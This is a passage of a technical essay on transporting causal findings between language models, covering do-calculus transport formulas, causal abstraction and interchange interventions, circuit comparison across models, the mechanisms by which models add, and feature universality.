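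2. Replace do(z) with an observation of z if every path that enters Z from behind, through an arrow pointing into it, is blocked.
3. Drop do(z) if the intervention on Z has no way to affect Y.

For each check, one first deletes the arrows into any variable that the experimenter has already set. The age formula then takes three steps:

P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

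= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)

The first line splits the effect by age. The second line uses rule 1 to drop s* from the first factor, because S reaches the outcome only through age. The third line uses rule 3 to drop do(x), because a treatment doesn't change anyone's age. For the biological marker, the first two lines are the same, but the treatment changes the marker, so rule 3 doesn't apply. Rule 2 turns P(z | do(x), s*) into P(z | x, s*) instead.

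In the language-skill example, the only path from S to the outcome is S → skill ← age → outcome. Skill blocks this path because two arrows point into it, so the overall effect transports without adjustment. Conditioning on skill opens the path, so the effect among people with a given level of skill differs between the cities.

A selection node that points only to X never matters, because the intervention overrides whatever normally determines X. Similarly, if two networks differed only in how they produce an activation that the experimenter overwrites, that difference would not matter, provided it could not affect the output in any other way.

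### Completeness, and what a negative result means

Failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gave an algorithm that returns a formula whenever the effect of X on Y is transportable. They proved that the three rules of the do-calculus, with ordinary probability, are enough to derive this formula. They also showed that the effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge. An s-hedge consists of two nested groups of variables, both leading to the outcome. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each group, a selection node points into each group, and only the larger group contains the treatment.

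To prove that an effect is not transportable, one constructs two models that agree on all the available data and disagree about the target. Bareinboim and Pearl's smallest case has X → Y, a hidden common cause U of both, and a selection node on Y. All the variables are 0 or 1, U is a fair coin and X simply copies U. With S = 0 for the source and S = 1 for the target, the two models are:

- Model A: Y = (X ⊕ U) ⊕ S
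- Model B: Y = S or (X ⊕ U)

Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ. In the source, both models reduce to Y = X ⊕ U, so no observation or experiment there can separate them. In the target, X equals U as long as nobody intervenes, and both models give Y = 1 every time. If someone in the target sets X to 1 by force, model A gives Y = 1 only when U is 1, which is half the time, while model B still gives it every time. (The paper attaches the two values to the models the other way round, which makes no difference to the proof.)

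So "not transportable" means that the diagram and the data don't determine the effect in the target. It might still equal the effect in the source. More data of the same kinds wouldn't settle whether it does, but further assumptions sometimes can. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis because they let any variable change the size of any effect. Assuming that certain effects are additive may make more results transportable.

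### Two language models

In an appendix on transportability, Joshi and colleagues ask whether a steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on some prompts would also work on other prompts or in other models. They say that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools that causal inference has for such questions. The two examples below apply Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas to language models, using invented numbers.

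Suppose that a researcher ablates the S-inhibition heads in a source model. Accuracy falls by 60 percentage points on sentences where the model has to work out which name is repeated, and by 5 points on sentences where some other clue gives the answer away. The test set contains 80% of the first type and 20% of the second, so the average loss is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49 points

The target model's users send the two types in proportions of 30% and 70%. If only the mix differs, the expected loss in the target is

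0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5 points

This is the age formula, with prompt type in place of age, and the only selection node points to prompt type. The calculation requires a count of each type of prompt the target receives, but no access to the target's internals. It also assumes that no selection node points to accuracy, which means that the ablation lowers the target's accuracy by the same amounts as the source's, 60 points on the harder sentences and 5 on the easier ones. This assumption is reasonable if the source and target are the same trained network in two different products, but if they are different networks, it is most of what the researcher wanted to find out. If ablating the corresponding heads in the target lowered accuracy on the harder sentences by 20 points instead of 60, the average loss would be 9.5 points.

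Prompt type could also behave like language skill. A researcher might sort sentences by template when the number of words between the two mentions of "John" is what matters. If that number differs between the two products, the loss for a given template would differ too, even in the same network.

The second example follows the biological marker. Let the intervention x be a patch in an early layer that marks "John" as repeated. Let z be whether a signal to avoid John then forms at the final position, and y whether the model answers "Mary". When the signal forms, the source model answers correctly 90% of the time, and otherwise 20%. In the source, the signal forms in 80% of patched runs, so the success rate is

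0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Suppose that the target differs only in how often the signal forms, which is 50% of the time. Its success rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The formula needs that 50% figure, which can't be found by counting prompts. If the value that the patch writes in also occurs naturally, and nothing else about those runs matters, one could find the figure by running the target on ordinary sentences and reading its activations. If ordinary sentences never produce that value, the only way to find the figure is to patch the target, and anyone who can do that can measure how often it answers "Mary" without using the formula. Someone who can't look inside the target knows only that that frequency lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

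The calculation can fail even with access to the target's activations. A harder sentence might make the signal less likely to form, and also make a correct answer less likely when it does. If the signal formed on nearly all sentences in the source but only on the easy ones in the target, the target's success rate given the signal would be higher than 0.9. In the diagram, arrows from S and from difficulty meet at the signal, so conditioning on the signal opens a path from S to the answer. A researcher who can measure difficulty can fix this by conditioning on difficulty as well.

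Using more than one source model can help, if the researcher doesn't simply average their results. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) objects that the usual ways of pooling studies amount to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes splitting the target effect into parts that can each be transported from at least one source. In the second example, one source model might supply the success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and another the rate at which the signal forms, if each shares the relevant mechanism with the target.

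### The shared graph

Both applications assume that the two models have the same causal diagram, as the theory requires. Bareinboim and Pearl state that each variable must have the same direct causes in both domains, though the functions relating it to those causes may differ in any way. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) presents the theory for economists with the same requirement. The requirement is mild for two cities such as Los Angeles and New York, since age is expected to affect recovery, and not the reverse, in both. But with two networks, the dispute is usually about whether they have the same causal structure.

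The requirement can be loosened a little by starting from the target's diagram and adding selection nodes to it, as Bareinboim and Pearl suggest. The 2014 paper mentions two situations that this doesn't handle, one where causation runs in opposite directions in the two domains and one where the source has all of the target's arrows and some more. The second could easily occur with circuits. For example, another model might do the IOI task the same way as GPT-2 small but have no backup name movers.

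Another line of work removes the need to know the diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, compare the outcomes of an experiment in the source with ordinary observations in the target. They look for a set of background variables Z such that

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

If the two sides match, then Z accounts both for confounding in the target and for the difference between the populations, unless two errors cancel. A match could in principle support transport without any experiment in the target, but the method needs the same variables in both datasets. Two hospitals can both record a patient's age, but there is no shared record of which activation in Llama corresponds to the output of head 7.3 in GPT-2 small. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, while GPT-2 small has 144, so their heads can't be matched one to one.

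If two runs of the same design use different seeds, every head in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other, and the wiring is identical, so the shared-graph assumption is true at this level. But practically every weight differs, so every component computes a different function of its inputs and every variable gets a selection node. Pearl and Bareinboim consider this extreme case and say it would prevent any exchange of information between the populations. The researcher would have to work out the effect from scratch in the target.

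Selection nodes also mark only whether a mechanism differs between two networks, not by how much. A weight needs a selection node whether it differs in the sixth decimal place or has the opposite sign. At the level of individual heads and weights, the theory therefore does not justify applying an ablation result from one network to another, even if the two differ only in their seed and behave almost identically.

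### Coarser descriptions

A causal finding can be transferred from one network to another only under a description that leaves out the details on which the networks differ. In the second example above, "the signal to avoid John forms" describes what some group of heads achieves, so it could be true of two networks whose heads differ in number, position and weights. There is some evidence that descriptions by function carry over better between models than descriptions by position. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* found that heads attending to the previous token developed very similarly in Pythia models with different seeds, but their positions agreed less well.

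The simplest way to make a diagram coarser is to merge several variables into one, which receives or sends an arrow wherever any of its members did. Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, studied when conclusions about effects within a single population carry over from the merged diagram to the original. If merging creates no cycles, any effect that one can compute from observations using the merged diagram is also computable using the original. Some effects may be computable only with the original diagram, because merging can introduce causal connections that weren't there before.

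Grouping a transformer's attention heads into variables can create cycles. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), a name mover in layer 9 (head 9.9) can send information to a backup name mover in layer 10 (head 10.1), and a backup name mover in layer 9 (head 9.0) can send information to a name mover in layer 10 (head 10.0). If each class becomes one variable, arrows run in both directions between the two variables, and the theory can no longer use the diagram. Merging the two classes into a single variable removes this particular cycle.

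Merging doesn't remove selection nodes, though. In Nykänen and colleagues' construction, the merged variable is a vector of all its members, so if any head in the group works differently in the target, the whole group does too and needs a selection node. Removing the node requires discarding information, for example by replacing the full output of the S-inhibition heads with a single number that records whether they signal "avoid John". This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes as a map from the values of fine-grained variables to the values of coarser ones.

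With suitable maps, two very different networks might both translate into the same small model:

repeated name detected → signal to avoid it → answer

One could then draw a selection diagram for these three variables and use the transport formulas unchanged. The 0.9 and 0.2 in the second example would be claims about this small model, and the 0.8 and 0.5 would mean that it has a selection node on the middle variable. But the researcher still has to justify the maps and every missing selection node. That justification risks being circular if the evidence has to come from the same experiment in the target that transport was supposed to replace.

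### Joining abstraction to transportability

The most direct attempt to connect the two theories is by Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, who say that nobody had drawn the connection before. They treat transport as a special case of causal abstraction in which both models have the same level of detail. Instead of asking whether one effect transports, they ask whether a single map K turns the source's behaviour into the target's under every intervention of interest. If P_s and P_t are the distributions in source and target after an intervention ι, the condition is

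P_s^(ι) K = P_t^(ι) for every ι

It matters that K is the same for every intervention. Felekis and colleagues prove that if the map may change with each intervention, a suitable map always exists, because it can ignore its input and return the target distribution. Fitting a separate translation for each experiment would therefore give no evidence that two language models work alike. A single translation that works across many different patches would be much better evidence.

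If a single map exists, every effect in the chosen set of interventions transports at once. The reverse doesn't hold, because each effect might be transportable by its own formula without one map that covers them all. Felekis and colleagues call this the compatibility gap.

They also cover two cases where the classical theory provides no number: when the effect isn't transportable, and when it is but there are no data from the target to put into the formula. For both, they learn the best approximate map and calculate an interval that contains the true effect, provided the target's mechanisms lie within a stated distance of the source's. This replaces the all-or-nothing selection node with a limit on how far each mechanism may shift.

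The invented example shows what such a limit provides, though with a much cruder calculation than theirs. Suppose that the signal forms in the target between 50% and 80% of the time, and that each of the two success rates is within 0.1 of its value in the source. The lowest possible overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the highest is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The patch might therefore fail more often than it works, so a researcher could rely on it only where a 45% success rate is good enough. The interval is only as trustworthy as the assumed limits, which have to come from evidence about the target or about models like it.

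In tests on artificial data and one real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect, but the general version was sometimes too wide to be informative. A narrower version requires the researcher to specify in advance which way the mechanism will shift. The practical algorithm is for linear models with additive noise, and transformers are not linear. More importantly, Felekis and colleagues assume that source and target have the same variables, diagram and interventions, and that the researcher knows which mechanisms may have shifted. Their framework could apply to two networks once someone has translated both into the same small model, but it doesn't provide the translation.

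### Open and closed targets

The theory is meant for targets on which nobody can run the experiment. This is common in medicine, where a second trial may be too slow or expensive. But if a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can run the experiment directly. For example, to find out what ablating a certain set of heads does in Llama, a researcher can ablate them and measure P*(y | do(x)) without having to derive it.

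Observing an open target model as it runs isn't a substitute for experimenting on it. Researchers can read every activation in an open model, so there need be no hidden variables, and Felekis and colleagues point out that without hidden common causes, every effect can be computed from observations in the target. That would include the effect of an ablation. But results of this kind generally assume that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. In a transformer, the earlier activations completely determine what a head outputs. In normal operation, the S-inhibition heads never output their average value while the rest of the network processes a sentence about John and Mary. That combination occurs only when someone creates it by ablating the heads.

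A transport formula can still be useful when the target model is open. If the target takes a lot of compute to run, the formula shows which quantities must be measured in it and which can come from a model that takes less. If researchers have found that the effect differs between the two models, they can use the selection diagram to decide where to look for the reason.

Whether a causal claim can be tested directly on a closed model depends on the kind of intervention. Joshi and colleagues distinguish interventions on inputs, activations, learned features and weights. Anyone with access to a chatbot can change its input and record the answer, so a claim about the effect of a prompt needs no transport from another model. The other three kinds require access that the company doesn't provide. None of the four is possible on a model that hasn't been trained yet.

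| Target | Change the prompt | Read activations | Change activations | Prompt-mix example (49 → 21.5) | Internal-signal example (0.76 → 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run the ablation | Run the patch |
| Closed, with text access | Yes | No | No | Computable if the loss for each prompt type carries over | No value, because nobody outside can see how often the signal forms |
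| Not yet trained | No | No | No | Computable only with a forecast of its prompts as well | No value |

For a closed model, outsiders can fill in the prompt-mix formula if they know roughly what its users ask. They can't check the assumption behind it, because that would mean ablating heads in the closed model. They can estimate the rate of the internal signal from the model's answers only by assuming that its success rates with and without the signal match the source model's. Suppose that ordinary sentences with a repeated name produce the signal in the same way as the patch, and that the closed model answers 55% of them correctly. With the source model's success rates of 90% with the signal and 20% without it, solving 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55 gives q = 0.5. But if the closed model's rates were 60% and 50%, q = 0.5 would produce the same 55%, and blocking the signal would lower its accuracy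 by 5 points instead of 35.

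## When two models have the same mechanism

The transport formulas apply to two networks only if one small causal model describes both. Whether one does depends on what "the same mechanism" means, and people use the phrase for at least four claims. The table shows what each claim means for GPT-2 small and an imaginary second model that also does the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

| Level | What the models share | Example |
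|---|---|---|
| Components | The same parts in the same places do the same jobs | Head 7.3 is an S-inhibition head in both |
| Kinds of component | Parts of the same kinds, connected in the same way, wherever they sit | Both have heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Algorithm | The same steps and intermediate results, whichever parts carry them out | Both find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other, but one does part of this in its MLP blocks |
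| Input-output function | The same answer to every input | Both answer "Mary" |

Suppose the second model gives the same answers as GPT-2 small but has nothing else in common with it. It might count how often each name appears and pick the least frequent one, so it would have no signal to avoid John that a researcher could block. If the two models use the same algorithm, blocking that signal should affect both, but a researcher still has to find where the signal is in the second model.

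Head numbers carry over between models only at the first level, which rarely applies even to two training runs of the same design. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

### Testing for the same algorithm

The usual test for a shared algorithm comes from causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Its central experiment, the interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching. The theory adds an algorithm, written in advance, that specifies what the output should be after each intervention.

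A small task from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues illustrates this. The input is a row of four items. The network should output yes if "first equals second" and "third equals fourth" are both true or both false, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm computes L (whether the first two items match), then R (whether the last two match), and then checks whether L and R are equal.

- The base input is A A B C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is no.
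- The source input is A B C C. L is false and R is true, so the answer is again no.
- If the algorithm processes the base input but takes L from the source, both L and R are false, and the answer is yes.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold L. If the network now answers yes, that is good evidence for the algorithm, because the network answers no to both inputs without the swap and so could not have copied the yes from either. If those activations held the first item instead of L, the network would still answer no, because the first item is A in both inputs. An algorithm that computes L and then does everything else in a single step would also produce a yes, so the researcher has to swap R as well to tell the two algorithms apart.

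Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm describes the network exactly if this accuracy is 100%, and approximately if it is lower. Two models then have the same algorithm, at this level of detail, if one algorithm passes this test in both.

### When the translation is too flexible

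To swap L, a researcher must know which activations encode it, and such a variable is rarely confined to a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent L. They train the map to make the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts, so there is a danger that a powerful enough map could produce those results whatever the network does.

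*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable (as strings of text are), that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, this works because each input produces distinct activations. A flexible map can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do next and produce new activations that lead to that answer.

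The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding one might require impossible amounts of data. But Sutter and colleagues trained maps and scored them on held-out examples. On the four-item task, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights. On IOI, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained Pythia models of every size they tried. Such maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

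Linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, gave more sensible results than non-linear maps. Pythia 410M begins to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. At least in this case, a linear map's score can therefore distinguish a model that does the task from one that doesn't.

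However, a linear map may miss variables that a network represents in some other way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also disagree about linear maps, which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive. It cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, as long as researchers treat linearity as an assumption. A claim that two models share an algorithm should state which maps the researcher allowed and how well the same maps do on untrained copies of the models.

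### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Even with restricted maps, several algorithms may pass the test in the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched tiny networks exhaustively and found many circuits and algorithms that met the usual criteria. A finding that two models both match algorithm A is therefore weaker than it sounds, because both may also match algorithm B.

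Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare two models without naming an algorithm at all:

1. For each model, find the circuit for the task and make variants by altering components outside it. These components don't matter for the task, so each variant should still have the original's algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's.
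3. Count how often each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

The two models get a score of 1 if this happens half the time, as with a coin toss, and 0 if it happens every time. Sun and Toneva call this score congruity.

They first tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among transformers using the four algorithms that sort the list first, but only 0.01 between those and transformers using the two that look for duplicates. Some of the sorting algorithms differ only in whether they sort upwards or downwards. Whether those count as one algorithm can't be decided by experiment, because it depends on how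 much detail the description keeps.

On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva suggest that a researcher who wants to interpret Pythia 2.8B on this task could study Pythia 160M instead. But their method starts from a circuit in each model, so someone has to analyse the larger model before checking whether the smaller one can stand in for it. Some of the similarity within each family may also come from shared training text rather than a shared algorithm.

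### Trott's five axes

Trott's paper, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes a different approach. It borrows from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical but researchers still match cells across animals by their gene expression, connections and firing patterns. The paper proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. For the S-inhibition heads they would be:

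- Functional. Ablating the heads in either model makes it confuse the two names.
- Developmental. The heads appear after about the same amount of training.
- Positional. They sit at a similar depth, such as 60% of the way through the layers.
- Relational. They read from heads that detect repetition, and the name movers depend on them.
- Configurational. Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

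Trott considers the functional axis the minimum for saying that two mechanisms do the same thing, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other axes can strengthen the case. Mechanisms can correspond on some axes and not others, so anyone who claims that a circuit "generalises" should say along which axes. Induction heads, for example, correspond across models on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has tested.

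The paper tests two of the axes on previous-token heads. Trott measured these heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and at 16 points in training. He ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. A head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the preceding token, and a model's trajectory was the highest head score at each point in training.

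The trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Strong previous-token attention appeared in every model after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their layers showed little agreement between sizes.

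These correlations are less impressive than they look, because most of the 16 measurements come from the first 1,000 steps, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. More importantly, the study measured only attention patterns and made no intervention, so it did not test the functional axis. A head could attend to the previous token in every model but affect the output in only some of them. Trott acknowledges this limitation and says establishing what the heads do would require a causal intervention.

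### Different circuits, one mechanism

Researchers may find different circuits in two models even if the models work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms inside single models, where that inference should be safest. Their task was to copy a word from a list. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common in the training text, or from a mixture. The task stayed the same, so a different circuit for each band would suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

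They used an automated method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They ran it three independent times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits.

In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same band had only 39% of their combined connections in common, barely more than the 37% average for two circuits from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from the method and the particular sample of words.

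The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that had appeared for only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% across the five models. They recovered less in the larger models, probably because those have more alternative routes and the method picks different ones each time.

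They also made interchange interventions between bands. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether those came from the same band. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits with similar function.

Finding no difference proves little if the tests can't detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model whether to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that six of them used separate components for each. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%,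 and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms in models trained to have them, but Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may not distinguish mechanisms that compete in an ordinary pretrained model.

A difference between two models' circuit diagrams therefore does not show that their mechanisms differ. Two diagrams of the same behaviour in one model may share less than half of their connections. Before interpreting a difference between models, a researcher needs to know how much the diagrams vary when the method is rerun on the same model. Even then, the comparison depends on whether the parts can substitute for one another. This is easy to test within a model, but testing it between models requires a translation of the kind described above.

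### One circuit, several mechanisms

Similar circuit diagrams can also be misleading. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. On a faithfulness scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit extracted from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of two mechanisms.

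The same thing could happen within what researchers call a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, and checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. One mechanism could include the other, the two could partly overlap, or the result could reflect how the method chose the connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a large asymmetry in Pythia 1.4B. Circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 72% on rarer words. They attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits from rarer words keep more connections. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. All seven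 involved IOI or the boxes, and none involved addition.

### How models add

Addition makes a good test of these definitions, because researchers have described how networks do it in at least six ways.

| Account | Networks | Intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Small transformers trained only on modular addition | An angle for each number, then the angle of the sum |
| Pizza | Other small transformers trained on the same task | An angle for each number, then the angle halfway between them |
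| Trigonometric addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | A point on a helix for each number, then one for the sum |
| Bag of heuristics | Large language models, including Llama 3 | Many partial clues about the result |
| Digit circuits | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Each digit of the result separately |
| Two pathways | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The rough size of the result, and its last digit |

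In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The clock algorithm places 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°, then rotates one by the other to reach 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The pizza algorithm adds the two points as if they were arrows from the centre of the dial:

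cos a + cos b = 2 cos((a − b)/2) cos((a + b)/2)

The sines combine in the same way, so the new arrow points halfway between the two numbers, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420° again. But the arrows for two numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 3 and 9, cancel out and leave no direction to double, so a network that used only one dial this way would fail on them.

The two mechanisms are different algorithms. Both represent numbers as angles and can give the right answer, but an intervention on the halfway angle has no counterpart in a network that uses the clock algorithm. Both occurred in similar networks that had learned the same task, so networks that closely match in design and behaviour can still use different algorithms.

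Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in three ordinary language models, using numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether the models use the helix, they patched in points from a fitted helix instead of the real activations. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, patching in the real activations raised the right answer's logit by at most 8.34, and patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21.

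In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix point for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the numbers and for the sum in all three models, and took this as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm. But the clock and the pizza both start with angles for the two numbers and end with an angle for the sum, so they differ only in the step that combines the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step, so the evidence supports a shared representation in the three models more strongly than a shared algorithm. They also say that the clock could be one of several methods in use, and that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two.

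The bag of heuristics, an account from Nikankin and colleagues, looks like a direct rival. As *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes it, each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result that falls within some range or leaves a particular remainder, and many neurons together favour the right answer.

But a neuron that follows the circle with period 10 responds the same way to all results with the same last digit, so it would probably count as a remainder heuristic. A neuron that follows the circle with period 100 responds most strongly over a range of values, so it would look like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found exactly these periods in the most important neurons of GPT-J, so the two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. They still differ on whether the model first forms a single representation of the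 sum, which later layers read, or combines the heuristics only in the output. The patching results favour a single representation, at least in GPT-J.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons that each affect one digit of the result in three-digit sums. They used another interchange intervention, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base problem and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source. When they swapped only the neurons for the units digit, the model answered 573, with the last digit from the source and the others from the base.

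In Llama 3 8B, the swaps changed the answer as predicted in 51% of addition problems for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These results come from the best of several settings and only from problems with no carrying, so it is only approximately true that either model handles each digit separately. The same intervention had about half the effect in the larger model, so even if the two models share an algorithm, the size of an effect in one is a poor guide to its size in the other.

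This account fits the trigonometric one for the last digit, because the circle with period 10 represents exactly that digit. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the tens digit. A position on the circle with period 100 depends on the tens and units together, so a model that relied on it could not easily change one without the other. But the two studies used numbers of different lengths, and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones, so both may be right about the sums they tested.

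Whether addition and subtraction count as one mechanism depends on the level of description. Baeumel and colleagues found digit circuits for both in Llama 3 8B, so the broad method is similar. But the two operations shared only 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons for each digit position, so they mostly use different components.

Changing how a problem is written seems to change the mechanism less. Naganna and colleagues gave three small Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit. However, the successful run already contained the right answer, and the neurons came from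 layers where the answer is readable, so some of the swaps may have just copied the answer into the failed run.

Baeumel and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who describe two pathways for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the result, and the other works out its last digit. For 347 + 231, the first would give "about 580" and the second "ends in 8". When the answer has only two digits, this is almost the same as computing the digits separately. With three digits, the two accounts lead to different predictions. If each digit has its own circuit, an intervention can change the tens digit and leave the hundreds digit alone, as it did in a third of cases in Llama 3 8B. If one pathway estimates the overall size, the tens and hundreds digits should tend to change together.

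## Whether different models learn the same features

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for numbers in three language models but could not show that all three add in the same way. Two models can share features without sharing the algorithm that uses them, but sharing an algorithm seems to require sharing features. For example, "the signal to avoid John forms" can be a step in both GPT-2 small and another model only if both represent something like that signal. Anyone who wants to apply a causal finding to another model therefore needs to know how far different models learn the same features.

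### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the hypothesis that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) put it in *Zoom In*. Their evidence came from image classifiers, where detectors for curves and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture appeared in several architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that correlated activity would not prove that two models had learned the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, are different features but would respond to many of the same pictures.

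Before the idea had its current name, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights, and all four reached about 58.7% accuracy. They then matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with it. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the networks learned some features every time and others only sometimes. Groups of units in different networks also covered the same small subspace without matching one to one. For example, if one network spreads information about faces over six units and another over five, the units can't all pair off, but both networks may have the same information.

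People use "universality" for at least four claims, which would justify different things.

| Version | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Some features recur | Looking in the target for a feature found in the source |
| Most features recur | Expecting a given feature to be in the target before anyone has looked |
| Whole representation spaces align | Fitting one translation between the models and using it for any feature, including those nobody has named |
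| Alignment grows with scale | Expecting findings to carry over more reliably between large models, including future ones |

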